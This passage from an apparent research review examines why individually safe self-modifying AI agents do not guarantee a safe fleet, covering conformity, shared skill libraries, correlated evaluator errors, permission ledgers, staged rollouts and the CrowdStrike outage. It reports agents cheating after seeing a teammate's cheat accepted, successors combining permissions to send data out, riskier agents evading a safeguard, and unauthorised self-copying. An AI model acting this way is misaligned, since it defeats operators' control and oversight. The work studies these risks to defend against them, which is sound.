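Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differ by one harmful task, six against seven. SafeEvolve was much better at keeping unsafe skills from being loaded, but it completed less work as a result.

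Each library in these experiments served only one agent. If the thousand coding agents shared a library, a malicious request to one copy could affect all the others. But a larger library would also contain more safe skills to choose from, so the rate of harm per task might be lower than in the experiments.

### Following the majority

Agents can also become uniform by choosing what most others have chosen, without copying any particular solution. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured this tendency in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

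Every agent started with one of two meaningless options, picked at random. One at a time, agents saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree.

Let m be the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

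P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The "majority force", β, measures how strongly an agent follows the group. At β = 0, agents choose at random. When one option has a small lead, its expected lead after everyone has chosen again is about β times as large, so β plays a similar role to the branching ratio. The lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At β = 3.5, a 60–40 split would become about 80–20 if everyone chose again at once, and nearly 99–1 the next time.

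The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractically slow above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models are now about two years old or more. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so today's models might do so in larger groups still, but this experiment did not include them.

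Agents in a fleet above its critical size can still conform. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the critical size to how well a model can detect a narrow majority in a long list. But agents recognised a 75–25 majority perfectly in groups of every size tested. If three-quarters of a fleet already used the same risky tool, the rest could follow in a fleet of any size.

The choices in the *Science Advances* study had no right answer, so following the majority did no harm. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted classic visual experiments in which one answer is correct. Agents that were almost always right when they answered alone gave way to group pressure.

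Opinions about values can shift in the same way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, in which groups of individually aligned agents could settle into stable misaligned states. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that removing the conditions that caused such a shift does not simply undo it. For an operator, this would mean that deleting the first bad example may not reverse the shift once most of a fleet has adopted it.

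The effect of interaction between agents is hard to predict from one agent or a small group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's existing bias, create a new one or reverse the model's preference, depending in part on the number of agents.

### Raw conclusions and tested results

The simplest way for an operator to fill a shared store is to let each agent write down what it thinks it has learned, but these conclusions are often wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted four kinds of error in the lessons that agents drew from failed tasks. Each kind appeared in roughly 20% to 53% of the updates reviewed, depending on the model and the task.

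In one case, an agent wasted its budget on an exhaustive search and recorded the search as a good strategy. In another, an observation that it helped to go back before starting a new search became a rule to go back from every results page. A rule like that could mislead a thousand other agents with different tasks, even if it was harmless for the agent that wrote it.

The conditions were unusually hard because agents learned only from failures and never received the evaluator's feedback. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified by hand as correct, agents did better on the tasks that had produced those lessons. But in four of five set-ups, these agents did no better on new tasks than agents without any lessons.

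MetaShare's signed records avoid one of these problems, because the system measures whether a change helped rather than relying on the agent's opinion. Bhutani and colleagues tested whether the content of the failure records mattered by replacing them with shuffled ones of the same length. On Polyglot, accuracy fell from 45% to 38%, compared with 28% with no shared records. Part of the full system's lead over having no records came from a switch to another underlying model. Without that switch, the full system scored 34%.

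These results concern speed and accuracy. Nobody has compared how many unsafe changes occur in fleets that share raw conclusions and in fleets that share tested results. Mao and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for testing, since controls that judged only usefulness reduced harm from 21.3% to 8.0%. Vaid's results also suggest that a short description of a failed change may be safer to share than its code, because written notes passed the habit to a fresh agent much less than a conversation did.

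However, a signed record reproduces any gap in the evaluator, so it could list the tool that skips permission checks as an improvement. If the evaluator also rewards speed, an agent that adds a careful check may lower its score, and the record will then discourage the other 999 copies from adding similar checks. Bhutani and colleagues warn that sharing spreads errors as readily as gains, and that failure records based on a single score can teach agents to avoid caution. They recommend keeping designated types of change out of the failure records or scoring them against a separate objective.

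## Why safe agents do not guarantee a safe fleet

A company that tests its agents one at a time can obtain a per-agent guarantee, which bounds what one agent does. It usually needs a fleet-level guarantee, which bounds what all the agents do together, including their joint failures and their total use of resources. Getting from one to the other can seem simple, since a fleet consists of nothing but agents. The argument has five premises:

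1. Each agent is safe when the company tests it.
2. The safety of the fleet is only the sum of its agents' safety.
3. The company can calculate joint failures from single ones.
4. Agents behave in company as they do alone.
5. The mix of agents stays as it was in the tests.

Even if the tests were thorough and every agent was safe, the conclusion could still be wrong if any of the other four premises were false.

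### Limits on a total

Some limits apply only to the fleet as a whole. Suppose the company can cope with at most 50 services restarting at once, and each coding agent may restart only its own service. All 1,000 agents could restart their services in the same minute without breaking that rule. No test of a single agent would reveal the problem, because one agent can't exceed the limit by itself.

Self-modification can also multiply authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend up to 100 units on payments and occupy one slot in the production system. The agent forks into two successors, each with harmless code changes. An evaluator that looks at one successor at a time finds that neither can do more than its parent could, so it gives each the parent's permissions. Together they can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.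 After ten rounds of such forks, 1,024 agents could spend 102,400 units, even though every approval would have looked correct.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also combine to allow a forbidden action. Suppose one successor keeps the right to read sensitive data but can't send anything outside the company, while the other can send messages outside but has no access to the data. If the first passes the data to the second, the pair can send it outside the company, which nobody authorised. Giving each successor 50 units of the budget would have solved the payment problem, but here there is no budget to split. The company needs a rule that covers the complete action, from reading the data to sending it out.

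### Records of single agents and pairs

The earlier calculations with correlated failures showed that failure rates for single agents don't determine how often agents fail together. Records of how often each pair fails together help, but they don't determine how often three or more agents fail at once.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents. Each succeeds on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. Within the 60% of tasks on which one agent succeeds, the other two each succeed on 46.5 percentage points, so their successes must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0 points. All three therefore succeed together on between 33.0% and 46.5% of tasks.

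The same records are consistent with a chance of between 13.0% and 26.5% that all three agents fail together. Multiplying the three agents' individual failure rates would give 6.4%. Two groups could have identical records for every agent and every pair, yet all the agents in one group could fail together twice as often as in the other. A fleet of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, and even a complete record of every pair would not show how often several hundred agents fail together.

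### Agents in company

A test of one agent usually leaves out the other agents it will work with. Vaid's coding agents rarely cheated when working alone, but nearly all did once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The solo test correctly measured how the agents behaved by themselves, but didn't show how they would behave after seeing that.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are each provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. For example, one agent might write scripts but never run them, while another runs whatever it finds in a folder that has only held harmless scripts. Neither does damage by itself, but if they share the folder, the second may run a dangerous script that the first wrote.

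Testing the agents together would catch this case. But the result might not hold for a larger group or different partners, since how agents affect each other can depend on how many there are.

### A riskier version that grows faster

A company can test all its agents together and still have a different fleet a few months later. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) studies fleets whose agents copy themselves or create modified successors. The mix of agents changes by selection, even if nobody intends it, when agents differ, their successors inherit the differences, and some agents leave more successors than others. For example, a company selects for speed when it assigns more services to copies of its fastest agents.

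Suppose 95% of the coding agents break a rule on 0.1% of their tasks, and the other 5% break it on 2%, perhaps because their release tool skips a check. The fleet's average is 0.195%, well below the company's ceiling of 0.5%. But the riskier agents are also quicker, so the ratio of riskier to safer agents grows by 10% each generation.

If the riskier version's share is f, the average violation rate is 0.1% + 1.9% × f. It reaches the ceiling when f = 0.4/1.9, or 21.1%. The ratio of riskier to safer agents must therefore rise from 5:95 to 21.1:78.9, a factor of about 5.07, which takes

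ln(5.07)/ln(1.1) ≈ 17.02 generations.

The fleet passes the ceiling in generation 18.

| Generation | Share of the riskier version | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.195% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 0.328% |
| 17 | 21.0% | 0.499% |
| 18 | 22.6% | 0.530% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 1.74% |

No agent's behaviour has changed, so repeating the original test on any of them would give the same result. The fleet would pass the ceiling in generation 9 with a growth advantage of 20%, and in generation 164 with an advantage of 1%. If the riskier agents also handle 10% more tasks each, the average risk per task passes the ceiling a generation earlier than the average risk per agent.

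A limit of 0.5% for every agent would have excluded the riskier version from the start. A limit on the fleet's average is weaker because the average depends on the mix of versions.

Safeguards can also change the mix of agents. In one of Cadotte's examples, nine agents each have a 1% chance per attempt of producing an unauthorised copy, and a tenth has a 51% chance. If each agent makes one attempt per generation for eight generations, with no selection, the expected number of unauthorised copies is 4.8. A safeguard then halves the reproduction of the safer agents, but the riskier one evades it. If the total number of attempts falls as the safer agents disappear, the expected number drops to 4.3. If the operator keeps making ten attempts per generation, it rises to 22.3.

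These calculations assume a very large fleet. In a small fleet, the riskier version may die out by luck. In Cadotte's model, if a fleet of two starts with one agent of each kind and the riskier one reproduces twice as fast, the riskier version has an 80% chance of taking over, whereas its takeover is certain in the large-fleet calculation.

### Growth that separate tests miss

Selection changes the proportions of a fleet, but copying can also change the number of dangerous agents. Suppose monitoring removes unauthorised copies quickly enough that each leaves only 0.5 successors on average. Every line of such copies then dies out. But the authorised fleet can keep producing new ones. With a authorised agents in the next generation for each one now, b unauthorised successors per unauthorised copy, and c new unauthorised copies per authorised agent, the expected number of unauthorised copies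 after t generations is

Uₜ = U₀bᵗ + H₀c(aᵗ − bᵗ)/(a − b),

where H₀ and U₀ are the numbers of authorised and unauthorised agents at the start.

Suppose 1,000 authorised agents together produce one unauthorised copy per generation, and each unauthorised copy leaves an average of b = 0.5 unauthorised copies in the next generation. If the fleet stays the same size, the number of unauthorised copies settles at about two. If the fleet grows by 10% per generation, the number reaches about 196 after 50 generations. Removing copies faster, so that b falls to 0.1, lowers this only to about 117, while halving the rate at which authorised agents produce them lowers it to 98. A test that follows one unauthorised copy until its line dies out would measure b but not the rate at which authorised agents produce new unauthorised copies.

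Two lines of agents can also shrink separately and grow together, for instance if one obtains the credentials that both need to copy themselves and the other obtains the computing capacity. In Cadotte's model, each line's numbers are multiplied in every generation by

0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x),

where x is the size of the other line. Without a partner, a line shrinks by a quarter each generation. If both start at size 1, the multiplier is 1.125 and rises as they grow.

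In a simulation with random births, size 1 stood for 256 agents. Lines that started alone fell to about 8 agents on average after 12 generations, and none grew in any of 32 runs. When the two lines could help each other, both grew in all 32 runs, to about 5,000 agents each on average. A short joint test could still miss this growth. In a version of the model without randomness, the combined size of lines that start at sizes 1 and 0.25 shrinks for seven generations before it starts to grow.

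The rules for copying can have the same effect when an operator switches between them. For example, there might be two pools of agents that all retire after one generation. Under one rule, each agent in pool 1 makes two copies in pool 2, and agents in pool 2 make none. Under the other rule, the roles are reversed. If the operator keeps either rule, the population dies out within two generations, because every agent ends up in the pool that can't make copies. If the operator alternates the rules at the right moments, the population doubles every generation, and one agent would have more than a trillion descendants after 40 generations.

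The danger doesn't depend on such perfect alternation, which is an extreme case. Cadotte also tried two rules under which every pool makes at least a few copies. Either rule alone shrank the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, but 58 of the 256 possible eight-generation schedules led to growth when repeated.

These are all mathematical models, and Cadotte notes that today's AI systems generally have only some of the features the models assume. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance and selection, but its designers control reproduction. The models don't estimate how likely these failures are in a real fleet.

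### Proofs about one agent

Some guarantees about individual agents carry over to a fleet. The simplest is a sound proof that an agent never does a certain thing, when the property concerns that agent alone. If every coding agent provably never writes to another service's files, the fleet never does either, regardless of its size or whether the agents' other failures are correlated.

A proof that an agent is safe in a fleet has to cover every later version of that agent and anything the other agents might send it. It also has to establish the right property. For example, two vehicles that are each proven to keep their distance from fixed obstacles can still collide with each other.

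Franco and Gershenson prove that no general method can decide, for every agent, whether it will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. For example, an agent might run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run the dangerous one. Anyone who could always predict whether such agents are unsafe could also predict whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. If memory, values and running time are limited, a method exists but may take impractically long. A developer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if it can use only a few simple tools.

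When agents pass work to one another, proofs about single agents can also establish a property of the whole chain. For two agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions:

- The next agent can accept the kind of output the previous one produces.
- The previous agent's guarantee, together with the rules for the handoff, ensures everything the next agent's guarantee assumes.
- The previous agent's rules allow no action that the next agent's rules forbid.
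- If the previous agent recovers from a minor violation, its state still meets the next agent's requirements.

When a guarantee holds only with a certain probability, multiplying the agents' reliabilities also requires that, given a valid handoff, the next agent's success does not depend on how the previous agent did its work. The experiment with shared models tested this assumption.

Cadotte describes a 2013 result by Kouvaros and Lomuscio about groups of identical agents. For certain kinds of properties and interaction rules, checking a group with as many agents as the property mentions establishes the property for every larger group. But the number of agents must stay fixed during a run, so the result does not apply to fleets whose agents copy themselves.

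### Adding up risks

The union bound also works for a fleet, provided that it includes harm that arises although no agent fails. For N agents with failure probabilities of at most p₁ to p_N,

P(fleet causes harm) ≤ p₁ + … + p_N + P(harm although no agent fails).

Each bound must hold for the agent as it works in the fleet, with its real partners, for the whole period. The last term covers cases such as the two successors that send sensitive data out together. Better tests of single agents can lower the sum but not this term, so the company needs separate evidence for it.

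### A ledger that divides authority

Zhu and Wang propose a ledger for budgets and permissions, kept outside the agents' control. Every new version of an agent gets its own entry, with a new number, one parent and a complete list of ancestors. Every protected action has to go through a program called a broker, which checks the ledger before allowing the action.

The rule for budgets is

amount already spent + amount active agents can still spend ≤ original grant.

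The first term includes spending by retired versions. If an agent has spent 25 of its 100 units, its successors can receive at most 75 between them. The ledger retires the parent in the same step that activates the successors, so the parent can't also spend those 75 units. A separate ceiling limits the total authority of all active agents, even if someone later issues a new grant.

The ledger addresses six ways in which a fleet can exceed its authority although each successor looks acceptable:

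| How the fleet exceeds its authority | What the ledger does |
|---|---|
| Two successors each receive the parent's full budget | Divides what the parent has left |
| Separate permissions combine into a forbidden action | Requires a single grant that covers the complete action |
| An agent returns from offline with permissions that its ancestor has since lost | Blocks all descendants that still depend on the withdrawn permission |
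| A crash during an update leaves both the old and the new version active | Makes the switch in one step |
| Restoring an old version also restores money it had spent | Treats the restored version as a new agent and gives it no spent money back |
| A new version obtains approval from a certifier under the same control | Requires a certifier under separate control |

Zhu and Wang tested the ledger on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it decided all of them correctly. A rule that compared each successor only with its parent's ceiling got 29 right, and its three errors involved a copied budget or inherited permissions. Refusing every changed agent got only 18 right, because it blocked all 14 legitimate changes. The researchers wrote the cases to represent the problems the ledger addresses, so the perfect score is evidence that their program follows its design,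 but little evidence of how it would handle problems they did not foresee.

Zhu and Wang also tried the ledger with the public code of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system's editing tool made one scripted change to an agent, and a new process started the changed version. The broker then accepted an action by the new version and rejected the same action by the old one. The test did not include the system's full self-improvement cycle.

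The proofs rest on ten assumptions. The hardest to meet in practice are probably that every protected action goes through a broker, that the ledger records every descendant, and that each action's description includes everything relevant to safety. The method also doesn't cover agents with more than one parent, so a successor that merges two agents' code would need a new grant.

If the coding fleet's release system were the broker and required a valid permission for every release, an agent could not bypass the check by rewriting its own tool. But the ledger would not stop 1,000 agents from making the same bad decision within their permissions.

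### Bounds for a fleet that copies itself

Cadotte gives conditions under which the expected harm from unauthorised copies stays limited, even if a scheduler changes the rules for copying in response to what has happened. Suppose that under every allowed rule, the expected number of authorised agents falls to at most a fraction q of its previous value in each generation, apart from newly admitted agents. If each agent makes at most one attempt at copying per generation, then

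expected harm ≤ b₀ + εd(W₀ + S)/(1 − q).

Here W₀ is the expected number of authorised agents at the start, and S is the most agents the company will ever admit from outside. An attempt produces an unauthorised copy with probability at most ε, and each such copy adds at most d to the harm. b₀ covers harm that occurs without any unauthorised copies.

Suppose a service has 100 agents in two pools, and the scheduler can again decide which pool may create authorised successors. Each agent makes one attempt and retires, and at most 75% of attempts create an authorised successor. Whatever the scheduler does, the expected number of attempts is at most 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400. An attempt in pool 1 has a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy that takes four hours to clean up. In pool 2, the chance is 5% and the clean-up takes one hour. The expected clean-up time is therefore at most 0.05 hours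 per attempt, and at most 20 hours in total.

Testing either rule alone would have suggested a limit of 8.75 hours, because the agents soon end up in a pool where they can't create authorised successors. Alternating the rules can raise the expected total to 18.3 hours, more than twice that limit but still below 20. The 20-hour limit holds whatever the order of the rules, because it is based on a condition that both satisfy.

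An average clean-up time of 20 hours doesn't rule out a much longer clean-up. By Markov's inequality, the chance that clean-up takes at least 100 hours is at most 20%, and that limit can't be lowered without more information.

The condition on q is also restrictive. A population that shrinks on average under every rule eventually disappears unless the company keeps adding agents, and if it adds them steadily, the total expected harm grows without limit. A company that wants to keep 1,000 agents indefinitely can therefore bound the expected harm only over a fixed period. If each agent makes one attempt per generation, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorised copy, the expected number of unauthorised copies over 100 generations is at most 10, not counting any that those copies make.

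Some rules that would allow growth become safe if the company limits how often it switches between them. In the example with 58 dangerous schedules, the population is certain to die out if each rule stays in force for at least two generations.

Self-modification adds another condition, because successors can inherit changes to the rules. Suppose an agent can be in state 0 or 1, both authorised, or in state 2, which is not. The original rule leaves every successor in its parent's state. One allowed modification sends successors from state 0 to state 1, which is harmless. A second modification then sends successors from state 1 to state 2. A company that checked the original rule and every change an agent could make to it in one step would find no problem. To be sure that successors stay in authorised states, the company needs a class of rules that includes the original and contains only safe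 rules, and every allowed modification to a rule in the class must produce another rule in the class.

Cadotte calls verifying such conditions for real agents at scale an open problem. Even complete success would control only unauthorised copying, and authorised agents can also cause harm.

### A reliability floor without independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a method for chains of agents in which every agent must succeed. It gives a lower bound on the chain's reliability, at a chosen confidence level, without assuming anything about how the agents' failures depend on one another.

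Individual agents' success rates are often not enough to guarantee that a chain of agents will succeed. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, a chain that needs all four could fail on every task, because each agent might fail on a different quarter of them.

The method also uses records of how often groups of agents succeed on the same tasks. With four agents, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. A linear program, a standard way to minimize or maximize a sum under constraints, finds the lowest probability of complete success compatible with the records. The measured rates are only estimates because the number of tasks is finite, so the method puts a confidence interval around each rate and finds the lowest probability of complete success that the intervals allow.

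In data from a four-stage chain, the success rates of the four single agents and six pairs implied that the whole chain's success rate was at least 0.2455. Adding the success rates of the four groups of three raised this lower bound to 0.4116 and narrowed the range of possible values by 85.7%. The bound rose because the extra data ruled out some of the worst cases that the pairs had left open, not because the chain became more reliable.

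A statistical model of the dependence between agents would often give a higher figure, but it can be wrong in a way that more data doesn't correct. In the three-agent example, a standard model puts the chance that all succeed at 39.2%, but the same records are also compatible with 33.0%. If the true chance is 33.0%, more data only makes the company more confident in a figure near 39.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, in such cases, the chance that the model's lower bound is correct falls towards zero as the sample grows.

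Their own method assumes that tasks are independent draws from the same mix, which would not hold if a fault affected many tasks in a row. When they allowed for somewhat more dependence between tasks than they had measured, the floor changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. If the company can run the complete chain on enough tasks, it can skip the linear program and calculate a floor from the number of complete successes.

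The number of patterns doubles with each added agent, so the program in this form suits short chains and could not handle 1,000 agents at once. The floor also applies only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. An agent that rewrites its tools may no longer behave as it did in the records, so the company would need new records after any change that could affect the agents' success.

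## Ways to keep a fleet from failing all at once

A bound on joint failure only shows how bad it could get. To reduce the risk, a company has to replace components its agents share with separate ones, or make sure a bad change reaches only a few agents before someone notices.

### Counting faults instead of reviewers

Suppose a change needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five read the same release log. If the log is out of date, that one fault can mislead enough reviewers to approve an unsafe change. He and Yu's "structural epistemic cut" is the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. In this example the cut is 1, even though there are five reviewers.

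The cut for a rule that needs m approvals is the smallest number of faults that together affect at least m reviewers. If no fault affects more than r reviewers, the cut is at least m/r, rounded up. It is never more than m, because m reviewers could each make a separate mistake.

Adding reviewers never raises the cut while three approvals are still enough, because the three who read the stale log can approve the change however many other reviewers there are. The company could raise the cut to 3 by giving every reviewer a separate source, or to 2 by requiring four approvals. With four required, a bad change would pass only if one of the other two reviewers also made a mistake.

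He and Yu simulated groups of three reviewers in which a fault had corrupted either everyone's evidence or only one reviewer's.

| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals, two votes needed | Unsafe approvals, three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

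The simulated reviewers were random draws with preset error rates, and the comparison left out faults in the models themselves. Using different models therefore had almost no chance to help, so the table does not show that it is useless. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing the same four arrangements on real models, but have not reported results.

Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, ran a related test in which eight real model services each had to find and repair an error in their input. When all eight received the same error, rather than errors drawn separately at random from one pool, the average failure rate rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the share of tasks on which all eight failed rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, and the share of tasks on which at least half failed fell slightly.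 The effect may be smaller than in the simulation because every service still received a corrupted input, whereas He and Yu's separate sources left two of the three reviewers with accurate evidence.

The cut counts only the faults that someone has listed, and discovering another common source can lower it but not raise it. It also doesn't account for how likely each fault is, so a cut of 1 that depends on a very rare fault may be safer than a cut of 2 that depends on two common faults.

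### What a different vendor leaves shared

Ghanem lists six things two AI systems can have in common: training data, model ancestry, training methods, surrounding tools and prompts, the type of check they perform, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors mainly changes the training methods and part of the ancestry. Both vendors may have trained on the same public code, and both models may read the same ambiguous release guide. This could be why, in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, changing both the company and the model had no consistent advantage over changing the model alone.

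Ghanem recommends remeasuring an evaluator's independence from the agents whenever the evaluator's model or the agents' model changes. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the machine's verdict first and adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem advises them to form their own judgement beforehand.

### Choosing a second evaluator

Different models can still make usefully different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' verdicts with human labels on whether research reports and the logs of coding agents met specific requirements. Three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on the reports and 20.6% on the coding logs.

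This overlap is still higher than independent errors would produce. The three models were wrong about 7% of the time on reports and 13% on coding logs. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent models would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on coding logs. Some requirements may have been hard for every model, and a wrong human label would make several correct models look wrong together. Even so, these figures imply that a second judge would be right on about two-thirds of the coding verdicts that the first got wrong.

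The models also erred in different directions. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But on research reports, GPT-5.4 was one of the more lenient judges. A company therefore needs to test a judge on the kind of change its agents make. Asking the same judge repeatedly also helped, but Peng and colleagues found little further gain after three to five votes.

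A second evaluator also has to be good enough. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, presented at ICML 2026), models had eight attempts at each of 86 competition math problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems, but when it chose among its own attempts, it picked a correct one on only 41.9%. A stronger verifier from another model family raised the second figure by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Those differences are three problems gained and two lost, so their sizes are very uncertain.

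The direction agrees with *Mind the Gap* (2024), which found that checking one model's answers with another helps more when the checker is more capable. But using a capable, different model isn't always enough. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worse at catching errors in Gemini's mathematical answers than in other models' answers.

Jain's verifiers chose among answers, whereas the fleet's evaluator accepts or rejects changes. Replacing a strong evaluator with a weak one may let more unsafe changes through. Adding a weak evaluator that can only veto changes the strong one has accepted cannot let more through, but it will block some good changes. If every evaluator must accept a change, two independent evaluators that each accept 95% of safe changes would together accept about 90% of them, and five would accept about 77%.

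### Trying a change on a few agents

Whatever evaluators a company uses, some bad changes will pass, so it makes sense to limit how many agents receive a change at first. Suppose the company installs a new release tool on 10 of its 1,000 agents. The tool has a hidden fault, with a 2% chance of showing on each agent each day. Over ten days, the trial covers 100 agent-days, and the chance that the fault shows at least once is

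1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If the engineers recognise the fault, the other 990 agents never receive it. If the company had installed the tool everywhere, about 20 services would have had problems on the first day.

A rarer fault needs a larger or longer trial. If each agent has a 0.1% chance per day of showing the fault, the same trial has only a 9.5% chance of catching it. Reaching 87% would take about 2,000 agent-days, such as 100 agents for 20 days.

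These calculations treat the agents' days as independent, but some faults appear only under a condition that affects every service at once, such as an awkward update to a shared library. If that happens on 0.5% of days, a ten-day trial has about a 5% chance of including such a day, whether it covers 10 agents or 500. The trial will usually miss the fault, which will later affect all 1,000 services on the same day. A trial would have to run for about 400 days to have an 87% chance of catching the fault, so the company would do better to create such conditions deliberately in a test.

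Small losses can also accumulate from one version to the next. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor at an important task, performance could fall 20 points over 20 versions without any version failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares every candidate with a fixed older version on important tasks, and requires a separate comparison before anyone replaces that older version.

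Trials of this kind are easier in a fleet than for a single agent. *MOSS* (2026) describes an agent that exists as one copy tied to one user's files and sessions, so it has no second copy to try a change on. It tests new versions on past tasks instead, and needs a way to restore the previous version because one that passes can still do worse in live use.

### An update sent to every machine

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but the disruption was widespread because large organisations relied on the software.

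CrowdStrike's program runs on customers' computers and uses detection rules that the company updates frequently. The definition for one type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the tests, and the first rules of this type that customers received, accepted any value for the last input, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the value. The software that validated new rules had passed it because it was written on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be available. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

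CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company had relied on its March tests, the validator and the success of four earlier rules. The company already released new versions of the program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release detection rules that way.

This case shows both the value and the limits of staged release. The mismatch entered through a staged release of the program in February and stayed hidden for almost five months, because only a rare condition could expose it. Once a rule met that condition, computers crashed almost immediately. Trying that rule on a small group of computers first would probably have kept the crash from spreading to the rest.

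CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that this did not restore computers already stuck in a restart loop. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were online again.

The company then corrected the number of inputs, made the program check that an input exists before reading it, and added tests for every field. It now releases new rules to successively larger groups, allowing time at each stage to watch for problems. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 the program could detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode. Customers could also schedule new rules to reach critical machines later than test machines, or keep a particular version of the rules.

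Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that security companies in its partner programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft was also preparing to let security products run outside the operating system's core, the kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. A new tool lets Microsoft send repairs to machines that cannot start.

CrowdStrike's rules are meant to protect computers quickly from new attacks, so releasing them gradually leaves some computers exposed for longer. A fleet would face the same problem when it needs an urgent repair. An emergency route that skips the stages would help, but a faulty repair sent that way would again reach every agent.

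### Holding back lessons

A staged release can fail if the trial agents write about their new tools in a store that the whole fleet reads. The company can slow the spread by having agents exchange lessons less often. Suppose each case of a bad habit causes 1.8 new cases per exchange, and engineers need two weeks to notice it. Daily exchanges allow 14 rounds in that time, enough for the habit to reach most of the 1,000 agents. Weekly exchanges allow two rounds and about six cases in total. However, exchanging lessons less often does not lower the branching ratio of 1.8, and might raise it because agents would read a week's worth of lessons at once.

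In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) delayed sharing among groups of three agents that each explored a separate Minecraft world. Every two game days, the system pooled the agents' written lessons, merged duplicates and recorded which lessons several agents had confirmed. Unconfirmed lessons entered the pool too. But agents could use each other's code as soon as it was saved. A company worried about unsafe habits might instead delay code and share written lessons immediately, since code can spread a habit more directly. It should also be cautious about confirmation by copies of the same agent, because agents with a shared prior may draw the same wrong conclusion.

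The delay is more useful if someone tests the lessons in the meantime. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests a lesson on tasks like the one that produced it and on tasks where it might not apply. If the lesson helps on the similar tasks but causes errors on the others, it is too general, and adding an explicit condition can narrow it.

*Hippo* (2026) describes a lesson that such a test might have caught. The program that wrote lessons could see that the reference answer to a task was "N/A", and it advised future agents to return "N/A" if nothing met a certain threshold. Agents followed this advice on three related tasks that did have answers, and failed all eight attempts at each. After the researchers withheld the reference answers and stopped the system from learning from lucky successes, every attempt succeeded. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

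Dividing a fleet into groups that rarely communicate can also preserve variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that research proposals were more varied when agents wrote alone first or worked in isolated subgroups, with only modest differences in quality. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a single search pool settled too early on one kind of solution and performed worse than separate groups that exchanged results when they got stuck.

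Separating agents helps less when every copy is prone to the same error. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), agents running four of the eight models tested came to agree confidently on false claims however the researchers connected them, because the small shifts in each exchange all went in the same direction.

Holding back lessons also slows learning. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with a shared memory needed 50 questions each to reach a success rate that one agent alone reached after 500. Sharing can also correct mistakes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) found that game-playing agents had recorded different false beliefs, such as that they had to throw towers rather than place them, and suggests that the agents could compare their notes.

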